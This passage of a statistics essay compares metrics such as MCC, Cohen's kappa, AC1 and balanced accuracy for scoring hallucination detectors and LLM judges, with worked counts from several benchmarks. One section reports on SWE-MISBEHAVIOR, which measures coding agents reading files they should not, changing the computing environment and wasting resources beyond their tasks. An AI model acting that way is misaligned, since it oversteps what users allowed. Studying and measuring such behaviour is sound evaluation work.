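Defenders can reply that people who act on flags do not need the number of true negatives. Someone deciding whether to delete a flagged sentence wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. Precision measures this, and once it is known, the number of sentences the detector correctly passed makes no difference. But the precision has to be measured on material with a similar share of hallucinations, because flags become less reliable when hallucinations are rarer.

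In some checks, true negatives cannot be counted. For *HalluDetect*, annotators judged whether each hallucination reported by the detector was correct, then listed any it had missed. They did not count the passages that the detector had rightly ignored, and there is no obvious way to do so, because a response can be divided into passages in many ways. Precision and recall can be calculated without this count, unlike MCC and kappa.

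The reply works well for flagged responses but not for unflagged ones. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, but someone relying on an unflagged response needs the share of unflagged responses that are hallucinated, FN/(FN + TN), which depends on the true negatives. The rejected reconstruction of the TEA-Bench counts has the same precision and recall as the real table, but 32 of its 36 unflagged responses are hallucinated (89%, compared with 17% in the real table), so using that detector as a filter would be pointless.

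Model developers may also want to know how often the detector wrongly flags a grounded response. In the TEA-Bench sample, it flagged 6 of 83 grounded responses (7%), a rate that also depends on the true negatives. Researchers who prefer precision and recall can meet both needs by publishing the four counts with them.

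## The case for the Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts of the confusion matrix in one number, including the true negatives that precision, recall and F1 leave out. The biochemist Brian Matthews introduced it in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structures, and it is a special case of an older statistic, the phi coefficient. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020), its best-known advocates, recommend it over accuracy and F1 for yes/no classification in all scientific fields.

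### How the formula works

MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros. In one column, each response gets a 1 if the annotators found a hallucination and a 0 if they did not. The other column records the detector's outputs in the same way. MCC is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations.

For yes/no data, the covariance is the share of items with a 1 in both columns, minus the share expected if the columns were unrelated. With N items in total, this is:

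TP/N − [(TP + FN)/N] × [(TP + FP)/N] = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / N²

A column in which a share p of the entries are ones has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is √[(TP + FN)(TN + FP)]/N for the annotators and √[(TP + FP)(TN + FN)]/N for the detector. Dividing the covariance by both cancels N² and gives the formula used earlier to recover the TEA-Bench counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

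With those counts (67 hallucinated responses, 57 flags and 51 in both groups), the covariance is 51/150 − (67/150 × 57/150) = 0.17027. The standard deviations are 0.4971 and 0.4854, and their product is 0.24131. The MCC is therefore 0.17027/0.24131 = 0.7056, as published.

An MCC of 1 means that the detector and the annotators agree on every response, and −1 means that they disagree on every one. At 0, the detector flags the same share of hallucinated responses as of other responses, so a flagged response is no more likely to be hallucinated than an unflagged one. Flagging responses by coin toss would give an MCC of 0 on average.

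The MCC is undefined when a whole row or column of the table is empty, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happens if the detector never flags anything, if it flags everything, or if the annotators give every response the same label. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a tiny number and let that number approach zero, which gives an MCC of 0. If every item falls into a single cell, they instead set the MCC to 1 when the verdicts are all correct and −1 when they are all wrong.

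These rules can cause sudden jumps. Suppose a model produces 150 responses with no hallucinations. A detector that flags none of them has an MCC of 1, but one false flag would reduce it to 0. For models that almost never hallucinate, the number of false flags is more useful than MCC.

### Why a high MCC requires both classes to go well

Chicco and Jurman argue that a detector can get a high MCC only if it handles most positives and most negatives correctly. A formula that Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) give in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* makes the reason clearer. It uses precision, recall, specificity and the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of unflagged responses that the annotators also consider free of hallucinations:

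MCC = √(precision × recall × specificity × NPV) − √[(1 − precision)(1 − recall)(1 − specificity)(1 − NPV)]

For hallucination detection in TEA-Bench, the four rates are 89%, 76%, 93% and 83%, and the formula gives an MCC of 0.723 − 0.018 = 0.706. A low value for any one of these rates would lower the whole product.

When MCC is positive, the formula implies that each of the four rates is at least MCC squared, because a product of shares cannot exceed its smallest factor. An MCC of 0.90 therefore guarantees that all four rates are at least 81%, while an MCC of 0.71 guarantees only about 50%. The claim that MCC is high only when all four rates are high is thus much more useful near the top of the scale.

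A high F1 does not guarantee that a classifier recognizes both classes. In an example from Chicco and Jurman, a test is used on 91 sick people and 9 healthy ones. It correctly identifies 90 of the sick people but labels all 9 healthy people as sick. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

F1 and MCC usually differ less when the positive class is rare. As the number of true negatives grows, MCC approaches √(precision × recall), the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, and the two means are similar unless precision and recall are far apart. On the peer reviews in *HalluPeer*, of which under 2% contained a hallucination, Claude Opus 4.7 scores about 0.85 on both F1 and MCC. Switching from F1 to MCC because hallucinations are rare may therefore change little. The switch matters more when the positive class is the majority.

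Chicco and Jurman also compared five classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. K-nearest neighbors had the highest F1 (0.87) and accuracy, but it recognized only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC (0.55, against 0.48) and recognized 69% of the healthy people, though it found fewer of the cancers (85% against 92%). The researchers prefer the MCC ranking, but a doctor who considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm might not. Each test set had only about 12 people, so such small differences could be due to chance, even though the researchers averaged ten runs.

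### The two labels in TEA-Bench

Sui and colleagues checked the detector on two labels, factual content and hallucination. Its F1 is higher for factual content, but its MCC is higher for hallucination.

| | Hallucination | Factual content |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.823 | 0.894 |
| F1 if the detector always answered "yes" | 0.618 | 0.855 |
| F1 with "no" as the positive class | 0.875 | 0.723 |
| MCC | 0.706 | 0.622 |
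| MCC if the detector always answered "yes" | 0 by convention | 0 by convention |
| MCC with "no" as the positive class | 0.706 | 0.622 |

The detector's F1 is higher for factual content than for hallucinations mainly because 112 of the 150 responses contain factual content. Labelling every response "factual" would give an F1 of 0.855, only 0.04 below the detector's. For hallucinations, the detector's F1 is 0.21 higher than labelling every response "hallucinated" would give. Both strategies have an MCC of 0, so the two rows are easier to compare by MCC.

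F1 also depends on which class researchers call positive. If "no factual content" were the positive class, F1 would drop from 0.894 to 0.723 without any change in the detector's verdicts. MCC would stay the same, because its formula gives the same result when TP is swapped with TN and FP with FN. The lower F1 reflects a weakness, since the annotators found factual content in 15 of the 45 responses where the detector found none.

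Researchers could fix this without MCC by averaging the F1 scores for the two classes. The average is 0.85 for hallucination and 0.81 for factual content, the same order as MCC. Chicco and Jurman acknowledge that this average behaves more like MCC but note that it is biased and far from standard practice.

The difference between the two MCC values is also uncertain. The usual large-sample formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.59 to 0.82 for hallucination and 0.48 to 0.76 for factual content. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) warn in *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* that such uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers. The TEA-Bench scores show that F1 and MCC can rank the same results differently, but 150 responses are too few to establish that the detector is better at finding hallucinations than factual content.

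### Whether MCC works on imbalanced data

Researchers often recommend MCC for classes of unequal size. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of how to evaluate medical AI, calls it robust for such data, and *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) calls it reliable. But Zhu (2020) argues in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* that MCC "deteriorates seriously" when classes are imbalanced and is unsuitable for measuring accuracy on such data.

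A detector cannot get a high MCC by giving every response the same label, even when the classes are imbalanced. But MCC changes with prevalence even when recall and specificity stay the same. If only 5% of responses were hallucinated and the TEA-Bench detector kept its recall and specificity, its MCC would fall from 0.71 to 0.49.

Lovell and colleagues defend MCC's supporters by pointing out that the statement Zhu criticises, that MCC works even for classes "of very different sizes", seems to come from Wikipedia editors. This defence is only partly convincing, since Chicco and Jurman had themselves described MCC as "unaffected by the unbalanced datasets issue".

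Chicco and colleagues were more careful a year later. They wrote that MCC describes how a classifier performs on a particular dataset, not the classifier alone, and that it might be best to ignore MCC if the prevalence in the dataset is arbitrary. This caution applies to any hallucination check that deliberately oversamples hallucinations, unless the researchers weight the results.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) raises a different objection, which applies even when the classes are equal. Suppose two detectors each judge 100 hallucinated responses and 100 others. The first misses 25 hallucinations and makes 25 false flags, for an MCC of 0.50. The second misses 50 hallucinations and makes no false flags, for an MCC of 0.58, although it makes the same total number of errors. A detector with 50 false flags and no misses would also have an MCC of 0.58. The paper treats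 the higher score for lopsided verdicts as arbitrary. It recommends expected cost instead, which requires researchers to decide how bad each kind of error is and average the cost over all items.

MCC's supporters could defend its higher score for the detector that makes no false flags, because a reader learns more from that detector's verdicts about which responses are hallucinated. Of the responses it flags, 100% are hallucinated, compared with 33% of those it doesn't flag, a difference of 67 percentage points. For the evenly balanced detector, the figures are 75% and 25%, a difference of 50 points. But a hospital that wants to avoid missed hallucinations would still choose the balanced detector despite its lower MCC, because it misses 25 hallucinations rather than 50. Expected cost is a better measure for this choice, as long as the hospital can put numbers on the harm.

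Imbalance can also affect how developers tune a detector, because the cut-off that maximizes MCC depends on the class proportions. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) proposes a version of MCC with an extra constant that weakens this dependence. Setting the constant to zero gives the ordinary MCC.

### When the annotators are wrong too

The guarantee behind a high MCC assumes that the annotators' labels are correct. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) tested what happens when labels are wrong, using simulated classifiers and reference labels with known errors.

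One simulated classifier was no better than a coin toss, and 30% of the reference labels were wrong. The classifier had made all the same errors that were in the labels, as well as others. Measured against these labels, it had an MCC of up to 0.65.

If half of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, a detector that guesses by coin toss is right about 500 times. If the annotators make the same mistake as the detector in 300 of the 500 wrong cases, those cases look like correct verdicts. The confusion matrix then shows 400 true positives, 400 true negatives and 100 errors of each kind, which gives an MCC of 0.60.

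Errors in the reference labels that are unrelated to the classifier's errors lower its measured MCC. Foody simulated a good classifier, with 80% recall and specificity, and found that such errors could push its MCC close to zero when one class was very rare.

Wrong labels distorted every measure that Foody tested, so they are not a reason to prefer F1 or precision over MCC. A high MCC shows that the detector and the annotators agree on both classes, but they could still share the same mistakes. This could happen in TEA-Bench, where the annotators followed the detector's prompt.

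### What an MCC of 0.71 says about errors

A precision of 89% means that about one flag in nine is wrong, but an MCC of 0.71 has no such direct meaning. *How to evaluate performance of prediction methods?* (2012), a guide for researchers who study genetic variants, explains that an MCC of 0.5 means 75% of a classifier's verdicts are correct if the classes are equal in size and the classifier does equally well on both. Under those conditions, accuracy is (1 + MCC)/2.

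For hallucination detection in TEA-Bench, this rule gives an accuracy of 85.3%, which matches the true figure because the classes are nearly equal in size. For factual content, it gives 81%, while the true figure is 85%. When the classes are very unequal, detectors with completely different problems can have the same MCC, as the following three invented examples of 1,000 responses each show.

| Hallucinated responses | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | MCC |
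|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 427 | 73 | 73 | 427 | 85% | 85% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 950 | 100% | 52% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 905 | 53% | 100% | 0.71 |

As with the detectors for peer reviews and code, the choice between 24 misses and 45 false flags depends on which error does more harm, and MCC does not help make that choice.

Chicco and colleagues point out that MCC is the geometric mean of two simpler measures. In a hallucination check, both are differences between percentages. In TEA-Bench, the detector flags 76% of hallucinated responses and 7% of the others, a difference of 69 points. Among flagged responses, 89% are hallucinated, compared with 17% of unflagged ones, a difference of 72 points. The geometric mean of 0.69 and 0.72 is 0.71. However, the four percentages are easier to understand than the MCC, and a reader who has them hardly needs it. Chicco and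 colleagues themselves say that no single measure can be as informative as the complete table.

### A 2026 check of hallucinations about images

*Seeing Clearly without Training* used MCC to check hallucination labels in RSHBench, a benchmark of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. Three language models judged whether each answer, or the reasoning behind it, contained anything that the image did not support. The researchers had people label 100 randomly chosen cases and compared each model's labels with the human labels. They chose MCC because it stays informative when one class is rare, and they also reported accuracy and kappa.

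The table also shows how well each model matched the other two in cases where those two agreed with each other.

| Model | Accuracy against people | MCC against people | MCC against the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 0.895 | 0.859 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75% | 0.513 | 0.807 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 0.317 | 0.577 |

Class imbalance was not a serious problem in this sample. The published scores are consistent only with a 61 to 39 split in the human labels, and accuracy ranks the three models in the same order as MCC.

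But accuracy, kappa and MCC all stay the same when the classes are swapped, so readers cannot tell from these scores whether 61 or 39 of the cases were hallucinated. If 61 were, 86% of Qwen3-Max's flags were correct and it caught 70% of the hallucinations. If 39 were, only 64% of its flags were correct, but it caught 82% of the hallucinations. The symmetry that makes MCC fairer than F1 in the TEA-Bench comparison therefore also prevents readers from telling whether a detector mostly makes false flags or mostly misses hallucinations. Publishing precision alongside MCC would have shown which count was right.

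RSHBench uses the majority vote of three models to decide whether an answer is hallucinated. It reports human agreement for each model but not for the vote, and the individual scores are consistent with a vote accuracy anywhere from 71% to 100%. High agreement between the models does not show that the vote is accurate either. Qwen3-Max had an MCC of 0.81 against the other two models but only 0.51 against people. Part of that gap may be because the comparison between models left out cases on which the other two disagreed, which were probably harder. But GPT-5.2 had no such gap, so a model's agreement with other models is a poor guide to its agreement with people.

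## The case for Cohen's kappa, and the agreement measures proposed in its place

Cohen's kappa measures how much the annotators and the detector agree beyond chance. It allows for errors by either, whereas precision and recall treat the annotators' labels as correct. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) to compare people who sort the same items into categories.

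### How kappa works

The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hallucination check, observed agreement equals accuracy. Chance agreement is the average agreement if the detector's verdicts were shuffled at random among the responses. In TEA-Bench, observed agreement is 85.3% and chance agreement is 51.3%, which gives the published kappa of 0.699.

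Kappa can also be read in terms of errors. The shuffled verdicts would disagree with the annotators on about 73 responses, and the real verdicts disagree on 22. Kappa is 1 − 22/73, so the detector makes about 30% as many errors as the shuffled verdicts would.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A detector that never flags anything has a kappa of 0 if the annotators find at least one hallucination, because its observed agreement equals its chance agreement. MCC is undefined in that case unless a convention assigns it a value. Kappa is undefined only when the detector and the annotators both give every item the same single label.

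### Why researchers choose kappa

Suppose two people each label 5% of responses as hallucinated without reading any of them. They will agree on about 90% of the responses, because both label most responses "no hallucination". Supporters of kappa think such agreement should get no credit, whether the labeller is a person or a model.

Researchers can also use kappa to compare agreement between two people with agreement between a person and a model, as in the study of chatbots and users with psychosis. The researchers adapted 16 messages from published case descriptions, collected replies from four chatbots, and asked seven yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. Two people answered all 448 questions with a kappa of 0.80, then settled their disagreements. Against the settled answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56.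 Gemini came fairly close to human agreement, although settled answers are probably an easier target than one person's first attempt.

The researchers chose kappa over F1 because they expected the models to answer "no" much more often than "yes". But if "yes" is the positive class and is rare, the choice makes little difference, because kappa approaches F1, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), as true negatives increasingly outnumber the other outcomes.

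F1 and kappa can be close, as with a filter for legal citations. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract citations from Italian tax rulings, then filtered out those that did not appear in the ruling. In a check of 264 citations, the filter caught 29 of the 31 hallucinated ones and wrongly removed 7 valid ones. With hallucinated citations as the positive class, its F1 is 0.87 and its kappa is 0.85. Treating valid citations as the positive class would raise F1 to 0.98 and leave kappa unchanged. Kappa therefore protects against an inflated F1 when the positive class is common, which is the opposite of the situation the psychosis researchers expected.

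Pooling several questions can undermine kappa's correction for chance agreement. Suppose the correct answer to one question is "yes" for 90% of replies, and the correct answer to another is "no" for 90%. A model that always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second would have a kappa of 0 on each question. When the questions are pooled, half the answers are "yes", so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.80. In the psychosis study, which also reports each question separately, a majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74 overall, but 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help and 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion.

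### How kappa differs from MCC

Written in terms of the four counts, kappa has the same numerator as MCC:

kappa = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / ½[(TP + FP)(TN + FP) + (TP + FN)(TN + FN)]

Both denominators are averages of the two products in the square brackets. Kappa uses the ordinary average and MCC the geometric mean, which is never larger. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than MCC. The two scores are equal when the products are equal, which happens when the detector makes as many false flags as misses. (They are also equal when the numerator is zero.)

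In TEA-Bench, the products are 57 × 83 = 4,731 and 67 × 93 = 6,231, with an arithmetic mean of 5,481 and a geometric mean of 5,429. Dividing the numerator, 3,831, by the arithmetic mean gives a kappa of 0.699, and dividing it by the geometric mean gives an MCC of 0.706. The difference of 0.007 is much smaller than the sampling error, which is more than 0.1 in either direction.

Sui and colleagues report both MCC and kappa to provide "a more robust evaluation", but kappa adds almost nothing to their other results. Precision, recall and MCC together determine the proportions of all four cells of the confusion matrix, so a reader can calculate kappa from them. The reported kappa is mainly useful for catching typing errors in the other scores.

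The gap between MCC and kappa widens when the detector flags far more or far fewer items than the annotators. The fine-tuned model in *HalluPeer*, which flagged 272 peer reviews to catch 20 hallucinations, has an MCC of 0.24 and a kappa of 0.11.

Two papers argue that MCC is the better choice when it and kappa differ. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa Should Be Avoided as Performance Measure in Classification*, describe unbalanced cases in which a worse classifier gets a higher kappa. They find that the two measures diverge most when the errors are concentrated in one part of the confusion matrix. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) Is More Informative than Cohen's Kappa and Brier Score in Binary Classification Assessment*, using examples in which they consider MCC more truthful.

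MCC and kappa can rank hallucination detectors differently, and the better ranking is not always obvious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated. One detector catches all 50 but makes 45 false flags, for an MCC of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.67. Another catches 35 and makes 15 false flags, scoring 0.68 on both measures. The first has the higher MCC and the second the higher kappa. Which is better depends on whether catching 15 more hallucinations is worth 30 more false flags.

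When half the responses are hallucinated, chance agreement is always 50%, so kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one. Two detectors that make the same number of errors therefore have the same kappa, but MCC is higher for the one whose errors are all of one kind. Anyone who considers that difference arbitrary has another reason to prefer kappa on balanced samples.

### High agreement with low kappa

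The best-known criticism of kappa is *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990). It shows that two labellers can agree on most items and still have a low kappa if one label is much more common than the other.

The table compares the TEA-Bench counts with an invented sample that has the same 22 errors but only 20 hallucinated responses.

| Sample | TP | FP | FN | TN | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
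|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA-Bench | 51 | 6 | 16 | 77 | 85.3% | 51.3% | 0.70 |
| Invented | 4 | 6 | 16 | 124 | 85.3% | 81.8% | 0.20 |

Verdicts unrelated to the labels would produce about 73 disagreements in TEA-Bench but only 27 in the invented sample, where most labels are "no hallucination". The same 22 errors are therefore only a small improvement over chance in the invented sample.

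Critics call this a paradox because agreement is the same in both rows, but the TEA-Bench detector is better at finding hallucinations. It catches 76% of them, and 89% of its flags are correct. The detector in the invented sample catches 20%, and 40% of its flags are correct.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs, do things their task does not require. The researchers used a language model to judge some kinds of misbehaviour from a log of each run. To check this method, three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of three models. The table shows agreement followed by kappa for three of the four kinds of misbehaviour.

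| Model | Reading the wrong files | Changing the computing environment | Wasting resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues mostly attribute the near-zero and negative scores to the paradox. Violations in the last two columns were rare, so chance agreement was close to 100%, and they argue that a few disagreements on the rare cases "mechanically deflate" kappa. They chose Gemini 3 Flash as their main judge because it had the highest average agreement.

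### PABAK and AC1

Critics of kappa have proposed measures that stay high when one label is rare. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) introduced the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in *Bias, Prevalence and Kappa*. With two labels, it fixes chance agreement at 50%, so:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

They also showed how kappa departs from PABAK. Let P be (TP − TN)/N, which measures how unequal the two kinds of agreement are, and let B be (FP − FN)/N, which measures how unequal the two kinds of error are. Then:

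kappa = (PABAK − P² + B²) / (1 − P² + B²)

In the invented sample, PABAK is 0.71, P² is 0.64 and B² is 0.004, which gives a kappa of 0.20. Nearly all the difference between PABAK and kappa comes from the shortage of hallucinated responses. Byrt and colleagues recommended reporting measures of prevalence and bias along with kappa, which is more cautious than replacing it. PABAK is calculated from raw agreement and adds no information to it.

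The statistician Kilem Gwet (2008) proposed AC1 in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability and Its Variance in the Presence of High Agreement*. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

AC1 = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c), where c = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the average of the two labellers' shares of positive labels. Gwet assumed that labellers guess only on hard items and that guesses match half the time. The formula estimates the share of guessed items as 4q(1 − q), and c is half of that share. The estimated share is highest when the labels are evenly split and falls towards zero when one label is rare.

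When a label is rare, chance agreement is therefore high under kappa and low under AC1 (82% and 18% in the invented sample). Gwet's assumption is reasonable for a doctor who can easily see that most patients are healthy. It is less safe for a detector, which may label a response "no hallucination" only because it gives almost every response that label.

The next table applies the measures to both TEA-Bench labels and the invented sample. It also includes two strategies that require no reading.

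| Labels | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA-Bench, hallucination | 85% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| TEA-Bench, factual content | 85% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| TEA-Bench, "factual" for every response | 75% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Invented sample, detector | 85% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Invented sample, no flags at all | 87% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In TEA-Bench, about as many responses contain hallucinations as don't, so the choice of agreement measure hardly affects the detector's hallucination score. It has a larger effect on the score for factual content, which three quarters of the responses contain. As a result, the detector does better on hallucination than on factual content by kappa, but worse by AC1. In the invented sample, a detector that never flags anything has a higher AC1 than one that catches some hallucinations.

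Several 2026 papers have nevertheless adopted these measures because of class imbalance. Zhao and colleagues, who study how language models compare pairs of answers, used PABAK and AC1 to check their annotators. In one set of 200 pairs, the two annotators agreed on 92%, and both considered 183 pairs equivalent. PABAK was 0.84 and AC1 was 0.92. These scores are good evidence that the annotators could recognise equivalent answers, but weaker evidence that they could recognise different ones, because few pairs differed.

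Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, use AC1 to measure agreement between people and language models on whether a document is relevant to a search. Only 27% of the labels in one dataset and 15% in the other are "relevant". The researchers group similar pairs of searches and documents, and in many groups nearly all the labels are the same. Kappa falls towards zero in those groups, while AC1 still varies, so the researchers use AC1 to find groups in which models and people disagree.

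This approach could miss the failures that matter most to someone searching. Suppose a group contains 50 documents, two of them relevant, and the model labels all 50 irrelevant. The model has missed both relevant documents, but AC1 is still 0.96, while kappa is 0.

Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered ratings that can count near misses as partial agreement. Two tax lawyers rated the model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5, and most ratings were 4 or 5. When rating whether an issue was too broad or too narrow, they gave the same score only 64% of the time but were within one point of each other 93% of the time. AC2 was 0.93, while a version of kappa that also counts near misses was 0.48. This gap is consistent with the lawyers rarely differing by much but often disagreeing about which issues deserved less than full marks. A researcher who wants to know whether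 the summaries are generally good can use the AC2 result, but one looking for the weaker summaries needs the kappa result.

### When a low kappa is the right answer

Defenders of kappa can reply that a low score on skewed labels is often correct, because the labellers have shown little ability to recognise the rare class. The results for coding agents support this. If the agreement figures and the kappas cover the same 200 runs, and violations were the rarer label, readers can calculate how many violations the annotators found.

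The annotators found only one violation involving changes to the computing environment, and all three models missed it. Gemini wrongly flagged 14 other runs, Claude flagged 3, and DeepSeek flagged 51. Claude's agreement with the annotators was 98%, lower than the 99.5% that a judge would have reached by never flagging anything.

For wasted resources, the scores are consistent with three violations. Gemini and Claude missed all three, while DeepSeek caught two but wrongly flagged 103 runs. Kappas near zero describe these results well. Gemini's verdicts on the computing environment would have an AC1 of 0.92, even though Gemini missed the only violation and the annotators confirmed none of its flags.

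The benchmark's main results rely on Gemini, which flagged changes to the computing environment in as many as 53% of runs for one combination of agent, model and task. If the reconstructed counts are right, the human check provides no support for those flags.

Kappa can be high even when one class is rare. When runs were labeled for reading the wrong files, the rarer label applied to 29 of the 200 runs, and Gemini's kappa was 0.85. Claude and DeepSeek had kappas close to zero. Each agreed with the annotators on 85% of runs, about the same as if it had given every run the more common label. The filter for legal citations also had a kappa of 0.85, although only 12% of the citations were hallucinated. If it had removed nothing, its kappa would have been 0 and its AC1 0.87.

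Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, similarly argue for correcting agreement for chance. They had six language models judge the safety of chatbot responses in English and five other languages. To see whether each model gave the same verdict in every language, they mainly used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can compare more than two sets of labels. Alpha was often low despite high raw agreement, and they attribute the high agreement to one dominant label "rather than genuine evaluation reliability".

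Raw agreement can hide differences in how consistently models identify a rare label. When the models judged whether a response to a request for advice was a refusal, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command-A each agreed with itself across languages in 99.9% of comparisons. But alpha was 0.86 for Gemini, which had repeatedly recognised the same few refusals, and 0.00 for Command-A, which had not.

But Command-A's score could result from a single "refusal" verdict among about 1,800 labels, and one verdict is not enough to judge how reliably the model recognises refusals. Without that verdict, alpha would have been undefined instead of zero.

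The same limit applies to the coding agents. Missing the only violation in a sample gives a 95% interval for recall from 0% to 79%. A kappa near zero may mean that a detector cannot find the rare class, or that the sample contained too few cases to tell. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by reporting how many rare cases the annotators found and how many the detector caught. If the annotators found only one or two, researchers need to label more rare cases. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw agreement together with a measure corrected for chance, which would at least alert readers to the problem.

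### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example.

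The verbal labels for kappa values can make a detector sound better than it is. When half the responses are hallucinated, a detector with a kappa of 0.61 misclassifies about 19% of all responses, and one with a kappa of 0.81 still misclassifies nearly 10%. The scale does not reflect which errors the detector makes or how much harm they do. It also uses the same cut-offs at every prevalence, although kappa depends on prevalence.

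Small differences near a cut-off can also change the description. The psychosis study calls the agreement between its two human raters "almost perfect" in one passage and "substantial" in another, where it reports a kappa of 0.80.

By this scale, the TEA-Bench detector's agreement with the annotators is "substantial", and Sui and colleagues call it "strong". The 95% interval for its kappa runs from about 0.58 to 0.81, or from "moderate" to the edge of "almost perfect". A reader could not learn from either word that the detector missed 16 of the 67 hallucinated responses.

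## The case for sensitivity and specificity

Benchmark developers rarely act on a single flag. Sui and colleagues, for example, use their detector to compare models and to see whether tools make a model hallucinate less, so its errors must not distort those comparisons. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that whether they do depends on the detector's error rate within each class, which sensitivity (also called recall) measures for hallucinated responses and specificity measures for the others. Unlike precision, neither depends on how common hallucinations are in the sample, as long as the responses within each class are equally hard to classify from one sample to the next.

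### How detector errors shrink the gap between models

Suppose a share x of a model's responses are hallucinated. The detector flags some of these correctly and some of the remaining responses by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Collecting the terms in x gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × x, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags both classes at the same rate. In a comparison of two models, the false positive term (1 − specificity) cancels out, so the measured difference in their hallucination rates is the true difference multiplied by J.

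The reconstructed TEA-Bench counts give a sensitivity of 76.1% and a specificity of 92.8%, so Youden's J is 0.69. If one model hallucinated in 20% of its responses and another in 40%, the detector would flag about 21% and 35%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1)/2. It ranks detectors in the same order as J but uses a more familiar scale, on which a detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The TEA-Bench detector scores 0.84, with a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.90.

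Collot and colleagues want a measure that does not depend on the class proportions, stays the same when the class labels are swapped, and counts errors on both classes. Precision and F1 do not meet these criteria. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa, because "[c]orrecting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known". This reasoning assumes that the annotators are right.

Balanced accuracy hides which class the errors fall in. A detector with 93% sensitivity and 76% specificity would also score 0.84, but it would flag 24% of the responses from a model that never hallucinated, while the TEA-Bench detector would flag 7%.

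### Balanced accuracy and sampling noise

Collot and colleagues compare pairs of detectors, which they call judges, on two private test sets, one for safety violations and one for response format. The MCC column is calculated from their published counts.

| Test set | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 8.3% positive | A | 76% | 85% | 32% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
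| Safety, 8.3% positive | B | 57% | 92% | 41% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Format, 20% positive | A | 25% | 97.5% | 71% | 83% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Format, 20% positive | B | 20% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

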